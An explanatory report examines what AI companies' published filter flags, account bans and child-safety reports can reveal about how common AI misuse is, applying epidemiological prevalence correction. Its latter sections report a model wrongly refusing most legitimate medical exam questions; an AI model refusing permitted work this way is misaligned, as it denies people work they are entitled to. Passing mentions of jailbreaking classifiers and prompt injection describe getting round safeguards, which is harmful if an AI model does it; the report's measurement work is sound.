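# What filter intervention rates can and cannot show about the prevalence of AI misuse

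## Filters, interventions and prevalence

Companies that offer AI models to the public forbid uses such as writing malware, planning biological weapons and producing sexual images of children. To enforce these rules, they run automated filters over the traffic, and they publish how many requests they blocked, accounts they banned and cases they reported to the authorities. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lists 11.4 million banned accounts for January to June 2026 on its Transparency Hub, along with 15,079 reports to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children.

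Such figures directly measure the companies' own activity, though it is natural to read them as a measure of how much misuse there is. The prevalence of misuse is the share of all requests, sessions, accounts or people involved in misuse, whether caught or not. To estimate prevalence from these figures, a reader has to know what happens between a person typing a request and a company publishing a number, and how often each step goes wrong.

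### From attempt to published figure

A filter is an automated system that checks requests to a model, or the model's answers, for prohibited use. Most filters are classifiers, which are programs that score how closely a text resembles a kind of misuse. Many of these classifiers are language models. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes several classifiers running at once, each detecting one type of harm, alongside a simpler tool that compares uploaded images with databases of known child abuse material.

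Suppose someone asks a model for an exploit, a program that uses a software flaw to break into a computer. The path from that request to a published statistic has six stages: attempt, filter, flag, intervention, review and published figure. Cases can drop out or be added at each stage.

Some would-be attackers stay away from a service because they fear a ban, and others take their requests to a different company's model. Neither group appears in the service's records. A count of blocks can also miss an exploit request that the model refuses, because the monitor then has no dangerous answer to block. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) treats refusals that the model learned in training as one layer of defence and misuse monitors as another.

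A filter checks only for the subjects its designers chose. In a July 2026 account of the cybersecurity filters on its model Claude Fable 5, Anthropic lists fraud without malware, cheating in games and captcha solving as out of scope. Separate filters cover some of these topics, and the company does not consider the others harmful. A filter can also err in both directions within its scope. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), classifiers sometimes miss dangerous content, and users can sometimes trick them with unusual prompts, known as jailbreaking. The company also deliberately sets them to flag some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls the safety margin.

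A flag marks a request, session or account as possible misuse, whether or not any action follows, and often little does. OpenAI's monitor has two tiers. A fast classifier detects whether a conversation touches on biology or cybersecurity and passes those that do to a slower "safety reasoner", which sorts the answers by type of threat and blocks the high-risk ones. A flag from the fast classifier may therefore mean only that somebody mentioned a virus. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran a two-stage filter on live Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic during December 2025. The lightweight first stage escalated about 5.5% of traffic, 110 times the 0.05% of queries that the whole system counted as refused. The paper calls the smaller number the "flag rate", but another company could reasonably use that term for the larger one.

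An intervention is an action that follows a flag. Anthropic can add hidden instructions that steer the model's reply, stop the reply, warn the user or close the account. On Claude Fable 5, the usual intervention was milder. When a filter fired, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Anthropic reported that this happened in under 5% of sessions at launch. An intervention rate is the number of interventions divided by a stated total, such as all sessions. Some interventions don't involve a filter. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes enforcement that begins with a complaint from another user, as well as enforcement that begins with automated detection. Other interventions have little to do with misuse in the ordinary sense, because Anthropic can also close an account for breaching its commercial terms or its policy on supported regions.

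At the review stage, people or slower systems take a second look, which can add cases as well as remove them. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its strongest models for 30 days, partly to find attacks that are spread over many requests and that no check of a single request would catch. Cases can be removed when banned users appeal. The company received 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026 and reversed 42,000 bans, about 11% of the appeals. That percentage is weak evidence of how many of the remaining 11 million accounts were wrongly banned, because innocent users may not bother to appeal and guilty ones may appeal anyway.

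The published figure then depends, sometimes heavily, on what the company decides to count. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) tested a defence against prompt injection (instructions that an attacker hides in material an AI model reads). The defence could allow an input, deny it or refer it to a human reviewer, and the paper scored the same run in two ways. With referrals counted as detections, the defence caught 94.77% of the malicious inputs and wrongly flagged 11.70% of the harmless ones. With only outright denials counted, it caught 0.80% and wrongly flagged 1.51%. The defence sent 68.5% of all traffic to a reviewer, which neither pair of figures shows.

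### What counts as misuse

All of this assumes that a request either is or isn't misuse, and that someone could in principle tell which. Misuse means using an AI service for a purpose that its rules prohibit, but a filter receives mostly text, which may not reveal the user's purpose. For example, a specialist hired by a bank to attack its login page and a thief who wants to rob the bank can send identical requests.

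Anthropic's July 2026 account sorts cyber requests into four categories, from the most clearly dangerous to the most clearly harmless:

- Prohibited use includes ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, and carrying stolen data out of its owner's control. The filters should block all of it.
- High-risk dual use covers activities that imitate an attack, such as penetration testing (breaking into a system to find its weak points), exploit development and the theft of passwords. Security professionals do this work daily. The legitimate case differs from the harmful one, in Anthropic's words, by "who is doing the work, and under what authorization?" The company expects to block these requests too, until it has better means of limiting access to people it can trust.
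- Low-risk dual use takes in scanning publicly accessible systems and finding flaws that other tools can already find. Anthropic expects to allow many of these requests, yet still blocks a large fraction as part of the safety margin.
- Benign use means debugging, installing patches, reading logs, studying for a certificate. The filters should let it pass, and the company regards any block here as a probable mistake.

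These categories describe activities, and the same activity can be misuse or legitimate use. Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly practise some of the prohibited activities, such as evading detection software. An intruder's request for help reading a stolen log file looks benign.

The mismatch affects even the term "false positive". Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) defines a false positive as a classifier firing on content outside its intended scope. The specialist whom the bank hired asked for an exploit, which is within the cyber filter's scope, so the block is correct by that definition. Measured against misuse, it is an error, because she was doing nothing wrong. A company could truthfully report very few false positives even if most of its blocks fell on honest users. From here on, this report uses the term more broadly to mean a flag on any legitimate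 use.

This difficulty is greater in biology. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and the developers of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, began by isolating toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic adds that sophisticated actors know about this overlap between legitimate and dangerous work and disguise dangerous tasks as ordinary research.

Knowing more about the sender helps. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, security professionals who prove their identity and describe their work can do things that the filters block for everyone else, so the filters now treat identical text differently depending on who sent it. But approved users still run into some blocks on permitted work, and OpenAI's list of threats includes trusted accounts that attackers have taken over.

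Human judgement is not fully reliable either. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), clinicians rated whether the model's replies to people in mental distress were desirable, and agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. They were judging written replies in their own field. A reviewer of suspected misuse has to judge a stranger's purpose, which is hardly easier.

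### The basic measures

We can set that difficulty aside by imagining 1,000 requests, each known to be either misuse or legitimate. The numbers are invented, and the share of misuse is probably far higher than on a real service.

| | Misuse | Legitimate use | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 45 | 125 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 855 | 875 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is 100 out of 1,000, or 10%. Sensitivity, often called recall in machine-learning papers, is the share of real misuse that the filter flags, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of legitimate use that the filter flags, 45 out of 900, or 5%. Precision is the share of flags that concern real misuse, 80 out of 125, or 64%.

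People easily confuse the false positive rate with the complement of precision, since both concern the 45 wrong flags. Those 45 requests are 5% of the legitimate traffic, which is the false positive rate, and 36% of the flags, which is the complement of precision. The gap becomes far wider when misuse is rare.

A company's logs contain only the right-hand column, so the company knows that the filter flagged 125 requests and passed 875. It would need further evidence to establish the split within each row.

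Sensitivity and the false positive rate also depend partly on the threshold the operator chooses. A classifier produces a score, and the filter flags anything that scores above the threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more misuse but also flags more legitimate use. OpenAI says that to detect a useful share of mental-health emergencies, it has to tolerate some false positives. Engineers can also set the threshold to produce a chosen flag rate. For several of their experiments, Cunningham and colleagues adjusted the thresholds until the filter refused 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot exchanges. The flag rate of a filter tuned this way reflects the engineers' target as well as users' conduct.

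### Requests, sessions and people

The table counts requests. Counting sessions, accounts, people or whole operations would each give a different prevalence. Suppose a service has 1,000 users in a week, of whom 999 make ten harmless requests each and one makes 500 requests, all for malware. The prevalence of misuse is then 0.1% if we count people and 4.8% if we count requests.

The share of users can also be larger than the share of messages. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, but only 0.01% of messages did. Misuse may not follow the same pattern as these signs of illness, but the same arithmetic applies. When people show signs only occasionally, among many ordinary messages, they make up a larger share of users than the messages with signs do of all messages. The reverse happens when people use the service for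 little else.

Error rates also depend on the unit. If a filter wrongly flags one legitimate request in a thousand, and its errors occur independently, about 4.9% of legitimate sessions with fifty requests will contain at least one flag. Under the same assumption, a filter that catches only 1% of malicious requests has about a 99% chance of catching a user who sends 500 of them at least once. Real errors are not independent, since a filter that misses one request tends to miss similar ones. Even so, rates per session and rates per request measure different things and cannot be compared directly, and a count of accounts gives a count of people only if one knows how many accounts each person holds.

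### One number, three unknowns

Whatever the unit, flags have two sources: misuse that the filter catches, and legitimate use that it flags by mistake. Adding the two gives an identity:

flag rate = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate

With the values from the table, the flag rate is 0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.125, or 125 flags in 1,000 requests. Precision is prevalence × sensitivity divided by the flag rate, or 0.08 ÷ 0.125 = 0.64. The identity also holds for interventions if sensitivity and the false positive rate are defined as the shares of misuse and of legitimate use that end in an intervention.

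Epidemiologists know this equation well, because medical tests also miss some sick people and flag some healthy ones. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, write it using specificity, the share of healthy people who test negative, which is one minus the false positive rate. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives the same relation, using the medical term for precision, positive predictive value.

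A company can read the flag rate on the left of the equation off its logs, but not the three quantities on the right. Suppose it publishes only a flag rate of 12.5%. The service in the table has that rate, but so do services with very different amounts of misuse. If 5% of requests are misuse, half the share in the table, a filter that catches 60% of the misuse and wrongly flags 10% of legitimate requests produces 30 + 95 = 125 flags per 1,000 requests. If a quarter of requests are misuse, a filter that catches half of them and flags no legitimate requests gives the same rate. So does a filter with a 12.5% false positive rate on a service with no misuse.

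Anyone who infers prevalence from the flag rate alone has therefore assumed values for the filter's sensitivity and specificity, usually without saying so. Edwards and colleagues think the lack of suitable information about these two values is perhaps the largest barrier to using the equation, even in their own field. Yet medicine often has a better test to compare against. In their example, a survey of HIV among pregnant women in East Africa, the rapid test's error rates come from a separate study that compared it with a laboratory assay. For AI misuse, the closest equivalent to the assay is a human reviewer, who reads much the same text as the filter did.

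## What the figures published by AI companies count

Estimating prevalence from flags requires at least a flag rate. The best-known figures from AI companies are six-month totals of bans or reports, published without the number of accounts or requests they came from. The figures also differ in what they count and which products they cover, and the rules behind them change.

### Anthropic's banned accounts

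Anthropic banned 1.1 million accounts from July to December 2024, the earliest half-year in its series. It banned 690,000 in the first half of 2025 and 1.45 million in the second. From January to June 2026 it banned 11.4 million, almost eight times as many as in the previous half-year and three and a half times as many as in the previous three half-years combined.

Anthropic may have changed what it counts. For the first two periods, it named only its Usage Policy, which forbids uses such as malware and weapons work. With the figure for late 2025, it also named its consumer and commercial terms of service and its Supported Region Policy, which limits where people may use Claude. It may have started including more kinds of ban, or it may only have described the same count more fully, so the first two figures are hard to compare with the last two.

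Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, a help page, gives three reasons for a ban: repeated violations of the Usage Policy, creating an account from an unsupported location, and breaches of the terms of service. Only the Usage Policy violations are clearly misuse. A student who signs up from an unsupported country to get help with homework can be counted in the same total as a ransomware gang. Because the policy violations must be repeated, someone who asks for malware once and gives up may never be counted. Anthropic gives no breakdown by reason, so the 11.4 million could be mostly misuse or include very little of it.

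Some of the banned accounts may never have sent a request. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 mentions a user who lost an account 15 minutes after registering, before typing a message (*离谱，Claude半年封杀1140万账号！申诉后仅4.2万翻案*, 2026). This is one anecdote, but a filter that reads requests can't have caused such a ban.

The number of accounts can also differ from the number of people behind them. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how three AI laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to have more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and train their own models on its answers. The same activity could be counted as three operations or by the number of accounts or exchanges.

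By contrast, a single account on the API, the interface through which developers build Claude into their own software, can carry the traffic of a whole company and its customers. Anthropic bases its warnings on the level of violations across the entire account. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* also applies to people who reach Claude through cloud providers, resellers or other companies' products. Many of them presumably have no Anthropic account to ban, so their misuse would be counted only if Anthropic closed the account of the business that served them.

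Anthropic doesn't give the number of active accounts alongside its total of bans either. If 100 million accounts existed at some point in those six months, it banned 11.4% of them, and if a billion did, 1.1%. Monthly active users, the usual measure of a service's size, would be the wrong number to divide by, because a banned person can open a new account and lose that too. Each replacement adds to the bans but hardly changes the number of people active in a month.

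### The eightfold rise

Anthropic does not explain the rise where it publishes the figure. 新智元 guesses that many of the bans fell on black-market accounts and that region checks caught many others. Both guesses are plausible, and stricter region checks could add millions of bans even if no more people asked for malware.

The rise in bans may also reflect growth in the number of accounts. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026), the company's revenue was $1.382 billion in the third quarter of 2025 and 8.4 times as much, $11.555 billion, in the second quarter of 2026. If the number of accounts grew at the same rate, an eightfold rise in bans would leave the share of accounts banned about the same. However, revenue is a rough guide to the number of accounts, since a business that automates its programming can spend several times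 as much without opening a new account.

A third possibility is that Anthropic got better at finding violations. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026) reported that Anthropic expanded its detection systems in August and September 2026, but that was after the half-year had ended. Even if Anthropic closed all 24,000 distillation accounts in the first half of 2026, they made up only 0.2% of the bans, far too few to matter.

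The next total will raise the same difficulty, because a new version of the Usage Policy took effect on 12 November 2026. *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the new version forbids using Claude to build networks of fake websites meant to influence search engines and AI answers, and lifts a blanket ban on personalised targeting of voters. Some campaign work that the old version prohibited could therefore be permitted under the new one.

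### A share of revenue

Anthropic gives one of its enforcement figures as a share of a total. In the registration statement for its planned sale of shares, the company estimated that customers who broke its rules brought in 5% to 7% of its revenue from January to September 2026. Revenue for that period was $33.242 billion, so those customers brought in an estimated $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion.

This estimate is closer to a prevalence than the ban count is, but it weights customers by what they pay. Someone who misuses a free account adds nothing to it, and one large company in breach of its contract could outweigh thousands of small fraudsters. Such breaches count because, as EconoTimes notes, the estimate includes customers who violated Anthropic's commercial terms as well as its usage policies.

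The estimate also covers revenue from customers who broke the rules, some of which may come from permitted use. If a firm's whole bill counts even though it broke the rules on only one day, the share overstates how much of the paid use was prohibited. Undetected misuse lowers the share, because revenue from violators Anthropic hasn't found is counted in the remaining 93% to 95%. EconoTimes reported that Anthropic warned the estimate may change as monitoring improves and it uncovers activity it had missed.

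### Child-safety reports

Anthropic breaks down its child-safety reports, but not its bans, by detection method. From January to June 2026, it sent 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, of which 12,614 (84%) came from hash matching. This method computes a short code, or hash, from an uploaded file and compares it with the hashes of known abuse images. Matches are rarely wrong because unrelated pictures seldom produce matching hashes. However, the method finds only material that somebody has already confirmed and added to a database, so it misses new photographs and newly generated images.

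A classifier for unknown material led to another 2,018 reports. It can recognise new images, but it makes the same kinds of error as any classifier. To guard against such errors, OpenAI has a human moderator look at possible abuse material flagged by its classifiers before the company reports it, according to its EU transparency report for 2024. Anthropic's last category, with 193 reports, covers grooming, enticement, trafficking and imminent danger to a child.

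These categories add up to 14,825. That leaves 254 reports unaccounted for, and Anthropic doesn't explain the gap.

Hash matches outnumbered classifier reports six to one, but that ratio depends on how much each tool catches as well as on what users upload. Hash matching may catch nearly every known file that people upload, while the classifier may catch only a small share of the new ones, so known material may not be six times as common as new material.

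Anthropic's figure of 15,079 counts reports, while its figures for earlier periods count pieces of content: 421 for the second half of 2024, 613 for the first half of 2025 and 5,005 for the second half of 2025. One report can in principle contain many files. OpenAI publishes both units, and its *Trust & transparency* page gives 126,597 reports and 126,226 pieces of content for January to June 2026. The two counts are nearly equal for OpenAI, but they may not be for Anthropic.

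The tools also changed. Until mid-2025 Anthropic mentioned only hash matching, and it first named classifiers alongside the figure for the second half of that year. But if a report is roughly equivalent to a piece of content, classifiers can't account for most of the latest rise, because hash matches alone in the first half of 2026 were two and a half times the total for the previous half-year.

OpenAI's total is more than eight times Anthropic's, but the totals alone cannot show whether OpenAI's users offend more often. That comparison requires the number of people who upload images to each service or the number of images each company scanned, and neither company gives these figures alongside its total. Anthropic also scans images only on its own services, so an image sent to Claude through another company's cloud may never be scanned.

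### What European law adds

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online services to publish regular reports on how they moderate content. According to the European Commission, these reports must include the accuracy and error rate of automated moderation. The ban counts lack this information. The standard template has fields for precision and recall, according to Maynard's *EU DSA VLOP Dashboard Data*. Maynard's dashboard collects the reports of very large online platforms (VLOPs), which first followed that template in full for the second half of 2025.

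With those two values, a reader could get from flags to misuse in one line:

number of cases of misuse = number of flags × precision ÷ recall

Multiplying the number of flags by precision leaves only the correct flags, and dividing by recall adds the misuse that the filter missed. In the invented service with 1,000 requests, 125 flags × 0.64 ÷ 0.80 gives the 100 requests that were misuse. This estimate depends on an accurate figure for recall. To measure recall on real traffic, a company has to look for misuse among the requests that its filter let through. A test on prepared examples isn't a substitute, because real users may write differently.

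The section on accuracy and "possible rate of error" in OpenAI's report for 2024 gives no error rate. It explains that trained staff usually review the violations that can lead to a closed account, and that a new version of OpenAI's moderation classifier improved by 42% on an internal test. The test measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises how well a classifier trades precision against recall across all thresholds. A 42% improvement on an unstated starting value does not show the classifier's precision or recall at the threshold OpenAI uses.

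OpenAI filed its 2025 figures in the standard template, and readers need its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* to interpret them. One item can produce several actions, as when OpenAI hides a piece of content and also closes its author's account. OpenAI counts warnings as suspensions of the service, although a warning may not affect the user's access, so anyone who takes the suspension figures at face value will overestimate how many people OpenAI shut out. Some categories overlap, so adding them up can count the same item twice. OpenAI also sorts user complaints by what the complainant alleged, even where its reviewers found a different violation or none.

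The data cover only five services in the EU: ChatGPT, its search function, GPTs (customised versions of ChatGPT that users build), a forum for developers, and the first version of the video generator Sora. They do not cover the API. Many of the actions concern publication more than conversation. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists measures that include stopping a user from sharing content, blocking a search result and restricting access to a GPT. None of these would apply to someone who asks ChatGPT for a phishing email and shares it with nobody on the service.

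Anthropic reported on an even narrower part of its business, covering certain features of Claude.ai in the EU from May to December 2025. Some of the data record web addresses that its search provider blocked at Anthropic's direction, which are unrelated to what users asked for. The eight months also don't match the half-year periods of the ban count. Anthropic says the format doesn't always suit a service like Claude.ai, which seems fair, since the template's categories largely suit services where people post things for others to see.

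The figures under the template's heading "own-initiative" moderation are also easily mistaken for a count of what the filters caught. Maynard distinguishes a narrow reading of the heading, which covers only what a company detects proactively, from a broad one, which covers all the enforcement a company starts under its own terms. Counts under the two readings can differ by orders of magnitude. Where the data from the large platforms allow a check, they fit the broad reading. Automated detection accounted for between 0% and about 99% of the total, depending on the platform.

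EU law has also produced one count of users. *EU weighing tighter regulation for OpenAI under Digital Services Act* (Williams and Meijer, 2026) reported that ChatGPT's search function had about 120.4 million average monthly active users in the EU in the six months to September 2025. Dividing OpenAI's EU actions by this number wouldn't give an intervention rate for search or for ChatGPT as a whole, because the actions concern all five services over a calendar year and many people use ChatGPT without its search function.

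### Other companies and other figures

Google, Microsoft, Meta and X also report under the Digital Services Act, but on their large platforms. Maynard's list includes Bing, LinkedIn, Facebook, Instagram and X, but no AI assistants. Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025) also covers products such as Search, Maps and YouTube. If YouTube removes a fraudulent video made with AI, the removal may enter YouTube's figures regardless of which company's model made the video. Those figures therefore do not measure misuse of Google's Gemini models, just as removals from Facebook and X do not measure misuse of Meta's models or xAI's chatbot Grok.

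OpenAI's transparency page gives no worldwide total of banned accounts. Such a total, like Anthropic's, would need to be broken down by reason, because OpenAI may suspend a hijacked account to protect its owner, or deactivate one whose owner fails to verify their identity or age. Case studies can't substitute for a total, since Anthropic describes the cases in its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) as the most notable ones, not typical misuse.

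The table sets these figures beside the one session rate that Anthropic published for Claude Fable 5.

| Figure | Unit | Denominator | Missing beside the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's bans, January to June 2026: 11.4 million | Account | None | Reasons for the bans, active accounts, number of people |
| Anthropic's revenue from customers who broke its rules, January to September 2026: 5% to 7% | Dollar of revenue | All revenue, $33.242 billion | Free accounts, undetected violators, type of violation |
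| Anthropic's child-safety reports, January to June 2026: 15,079 | Report | None | Images scanned, number of people, source of 254 reports |
| OpenAI's child-safety reports, January to June 2026: 126,597 | Report | None | Images scanned, number of people |
| OpenAI's EU moderation actions, 2025 | Action, sometimes several per item | None that matches; EU user count for ChatGPT search only | API traffic, users outside the EU |
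| Anthropic's EU moderation data, May to December 2025 | Action on an account or a web address | None that matches | API traffic, other Claude.ai features, users outside the EU |
| Claude Fable 5 sessions in which a weaker model answered, at launch: under 5% | Session | All Fable 5 sessions | Share of these sessions that involved misuse, misuse in the other sessions |

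## False positives when misuse is rare

The session rate for Claude Fable 5 has a proper denominator, but it includes both correct and wrong flags. When misuse is rare, nearly all the flags can be wrong even if the filter seldom flags a harmless session.

A hypothetical service has 10 million sessions in a month, of which 1,000 are misuse. Its filter has a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.5%.

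| | Misuse | Legitimate use | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 49,995 | 50,895 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 9,949,005 | 9,949,105 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,999,000 | 10,000,000 |

Only 900 of the 50,895 flagged sessions are misuse, a precision of 1.8%, so a reviewer would have to open about 57 flagged sessions on average to find one case. Precision is this low because misuse is rare. The same filter would have a precision of 95% on a service where 10% of sessions were misuse. For half the flags to be right on this service, the false positive rate would have to fall from 0.5% to 0.009%.

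If misuse doubles to 2,000 sessions, the filter catches 900 more of them, and the total number of flags rises by about 900, to 51,790. If misuse stays at 1,000 sessions but the false positive rate goes from 0.50% to 0.51%, the total rises by about 1,000. Someone who sees only the total can't tell a doubling of misuse from one extra mistake in every 10,000 legitimate sessions. If all misuse stopped, the filter would still raise 50,000 flags, only 1.8% fewer than with 1,000 misuse sessions.

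### Correcting the flag rate

If the filter's error rates are known, simple algebra separates the two kinds of flag. It starts from the identity for the flag rate:

flag rate = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate

Multiplying out the last term and collecting everything that contains prevalence gives:

flag rate = false positive rate + prevalence × (sensitivity − false positive rate)

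Subtracting the false positive rate from both sides and dividing by the bracket gives the correction:

prevalence = (flag rate − false positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false positive rate)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan-Gladen estimator. *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (Rogan and Gladen, 1978) showed that the share of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is. The numerator subtracts the flags that the filter would raise if there were no misuse. The denominator is the probability that the filter flags a misuse session minus the probability that it flags a legitimate one. If the two probabilities are equal, the flags carry no information about prevalence, as Edwards and colleagues point out.

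For the service above, the correction gives (0.50895% − 0.5%) ÷ (90% − 0.5%) = 0.01%, or 1,000 sessions, which is correct. But this works only because the example specifies the exact false positive rate. The next table keeps the 50,895 flags and the sensitivity the same and changes only the false positive rate that an analyst assumes.

| Assumed false positive rate | Estimated misuse sessions |
|---|---|
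| 0% | 56,550 |
| 0.45% | 6,583 |
| 0.49% | 2,117 |
| 0.50% | 1,000 |
| 0.50895% | 0 |
| 0.51% | −117 |

An error of a hundredth of a percentage point in the false positive rate either doubles the estimate or pushes it below zero. Errors in sensitivity affect the estimate much less here. An analyst who believed that the filter caught 60% of misuse, when it caught 90%, would estimate 1,504 sessions of misuse.

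At an assumed false positive rate of 0.50895%, false positives account for every flag, and the estimated prevalence of misuse is zero. According to Edwards and colleagues, a negative estimate means that the assumed error rates could not have produced the observed flag rate, so an analyst can rule out that combination of error rates.

A company can measure its false positive rate by running the filter on sessions it knows to be legitimate. With 10,000 such sessions and a true rate of 0.5%, the 95% margin of error is about 0.14 percentage points. The corrected estimate of misuse sessions then has a margin of about 15,000 either way, when the true number is 1,000. To narrow that margin to 1,000, the company would need about 2.4 million known legitimate sessions.

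The same problem occurs in medicine at much higher prevalence. In the HIV survey Edwards and colleagues use as an example, 12 of 225 women tested positive, or 5.3%. The correction lowered this to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the data were compatible with no HIV in the group. Most of the uncertainty came from the false positive rate, because the study that measured it included only 32 women without HIV, one of whom tested positive.

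A better-known case is the 2020 survey of Covid-19 antibodies in Santa Clara County, California. About 1.5% of the tests came back positive, and the test's measured false positive rate was 0.5%. *Bayesian Beta-Binomial Prevalence Estimation Using an Imperfect Test* (2020) found that the probability distribution for prevalence had two peaks, one at zero. *Estimation of Covid-19 Prevalence from Serology Tests* (2020) also found that zero was plausible given the data, but favoured a higher range, partly because common sense ruled out zero infections in a county of two million people. Common sense also rules out zero misuse on a large AI service, but it doesn't help to decide whether 100 sessions or 5,000 involved misuse.

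### Error rates from another population

The correction also assumes that an error rate measured in a test holds on live traffic. Wu and Resnick (2024), in *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, work out what has to stay the same for this to be true. In their framework, researchers compare a classifier's scores with human labels on a sample from one collection of texts, then estimate prevalence in a second, unlabelled collection. To do this, they must assume that the two collections have something in common.

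Analysts might assume that misuse and legitimate texts each have the same distribution of classifier scores in the new collection as in the old one. Sensitivity and the false positive rate then stay the same, so the Rogan-Gladen correction works even if misuse has become more or less common. Or they might assume that texts with a given score are as likely to be misuse as before. For example, if 30% of the texts with a score of 0.7 were misuse in the old collection, 30% are in the new one. Under that assumption, the error rates generally change when the mix of scores changes, which makes the correction inaccurate.

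Wu and Resnick tested both approaches on simulated data. When a score kept its meaning and the classifier was weak, a method that assumed fixed error patterns estimated prevalence at 98%, although the true value was 33%. With a strong classifier, the same mistake produced a much smaller error, an estimate of 63% against a true 60%. That is only partly reassuring for AI misuse, because an error of three percentage points on a service with 10 million sessions would be 300,000 sessions.

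The false positive rate is an average over all legitimate use, so it can change when the mix of uses changes. Suppose a filter wrongly flags 10% of legitimate biology sessions and 0.1% of all other legitimate sessions. If biology makes up 4% of legitimate use, the overall rate is about 0.5%. If exam season raises biology's share to 5%, the overall rate rises to about 0.6%. The service then gets almost 10,000 extra flags, compared with about 900 if misuse had doubled.

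Public test sets are an even less certain guide. In *CorrectGuard*, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) ran three openly available filters on 13 datasets of attacks, harmful requests and harmless text. On average across the datasets, the filters wrongly flagged 6% to 10% of the harmless text and missed 46% to 59% of the attacks and harmful requests. A 6% rate would produce 600,000 wrong flags on the service above, though there is little reason to expect the same rate there. Checking the live traffic would be better, but the researchers, who work at Microsoft, note that privacy policies and contracts can forbid anyone from reading it.

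### Wrongful blocks by Claude Fable 5

Several outside groups tested Claude Fable 5 in mid-2026, and their results show how much the rate of wrongful blocking depends on the material. They mostly used benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. These questions are meant to measure the model's ability, and many come from exams, so practically every block on them is a false positive.

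The most detailed results come from *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026), which tested Fable 5 and three other models on eight sets of medical questions. Fable 5 refused 17.4% of the questions in MedQA, which resembles the US medical licensing exam, while the other models refused 0.4% or less. On RareBench, which asks for diagnoses from a list of symptoms, Fable 5 refused 1,115 of 1,122 questions. When the researchers reworded the prompt to remove its clinical framing, it still refused 1,011 of those 1,115.

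Subject matter helps explain the pattern, since 92% of the MedQA refusals were on the basic science that students learn before they see patients. Difficulty doesn't explain it, because the other three models all correctly answered 215 of the 258 MedQA questions that Fable 5 refused or got wrong.

Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, counted how often the weaker model Claude Opus 4.8 took over. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, collected results from other testers. The anonymous *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* is a much smaller test, with 15 questions per subject.

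| Material | Share that Fable 5 refused or passed to a weaker model | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Rare-disease diagnosis (RareBench) | 99.4% | Okonkwo and colleagues |
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 | *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* |
| Images of diseased tissue (PathVQA) | 41.5% | Okonkwo and colleagues |
| Long tasks for AI agents (Agents' Last Exam) | About 35% | *Claude's Benchmark Problems* |
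| Questions on medical research papers (PubMedQA) | 20.0% | Okonkwo and colleagues |
| Medical licensing questions (MedQA) | 17.4% | Okonkwo and colleagues |
| Expert questions in many fields (Humanity's Last Exam) | 9% | Artificial Analysis |
| Office and professional work (GDPval-AA) | 2% | Artificial Analysis |
| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 | *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* |

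Results differed even within cybersecurity. In the anonymous test, the filter blocked none of 15 exam questions about computer security, whereas Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026), a page of results from another testing company, describes a high rate of refusals on cyber-related questions. Practical tasks may trigger the filter when questions about concepts do not.

Okonkwo and colleagues could not establish that Anthropic's filters caused the refusals. They expected the weaker model to answer flagged questions, as Anthropic had described, but it never did. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* offers an explanation. Anthropic's own apps switch to the weaker model automatically, but on the API, which Okonkwo and colleagues used, a flagged question gets a refusal unless the tester has turned the fallback on.

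Medical students are not typical users, so these percentages can't be used as the false positive rate on real traffic. If Fable 5 wrongly flagged 17.4% of all legitimate sessions, the rate it had on MedQA questions, more than 5% of sessions would have triggered the weaker model, unless nearly all use were misuse that the filter missed. With that false positive rate, a sensitivity of 90% and a flag rate of 5%, the Rogan-Gladen correction gives an impossible prevalence of minus 17%.

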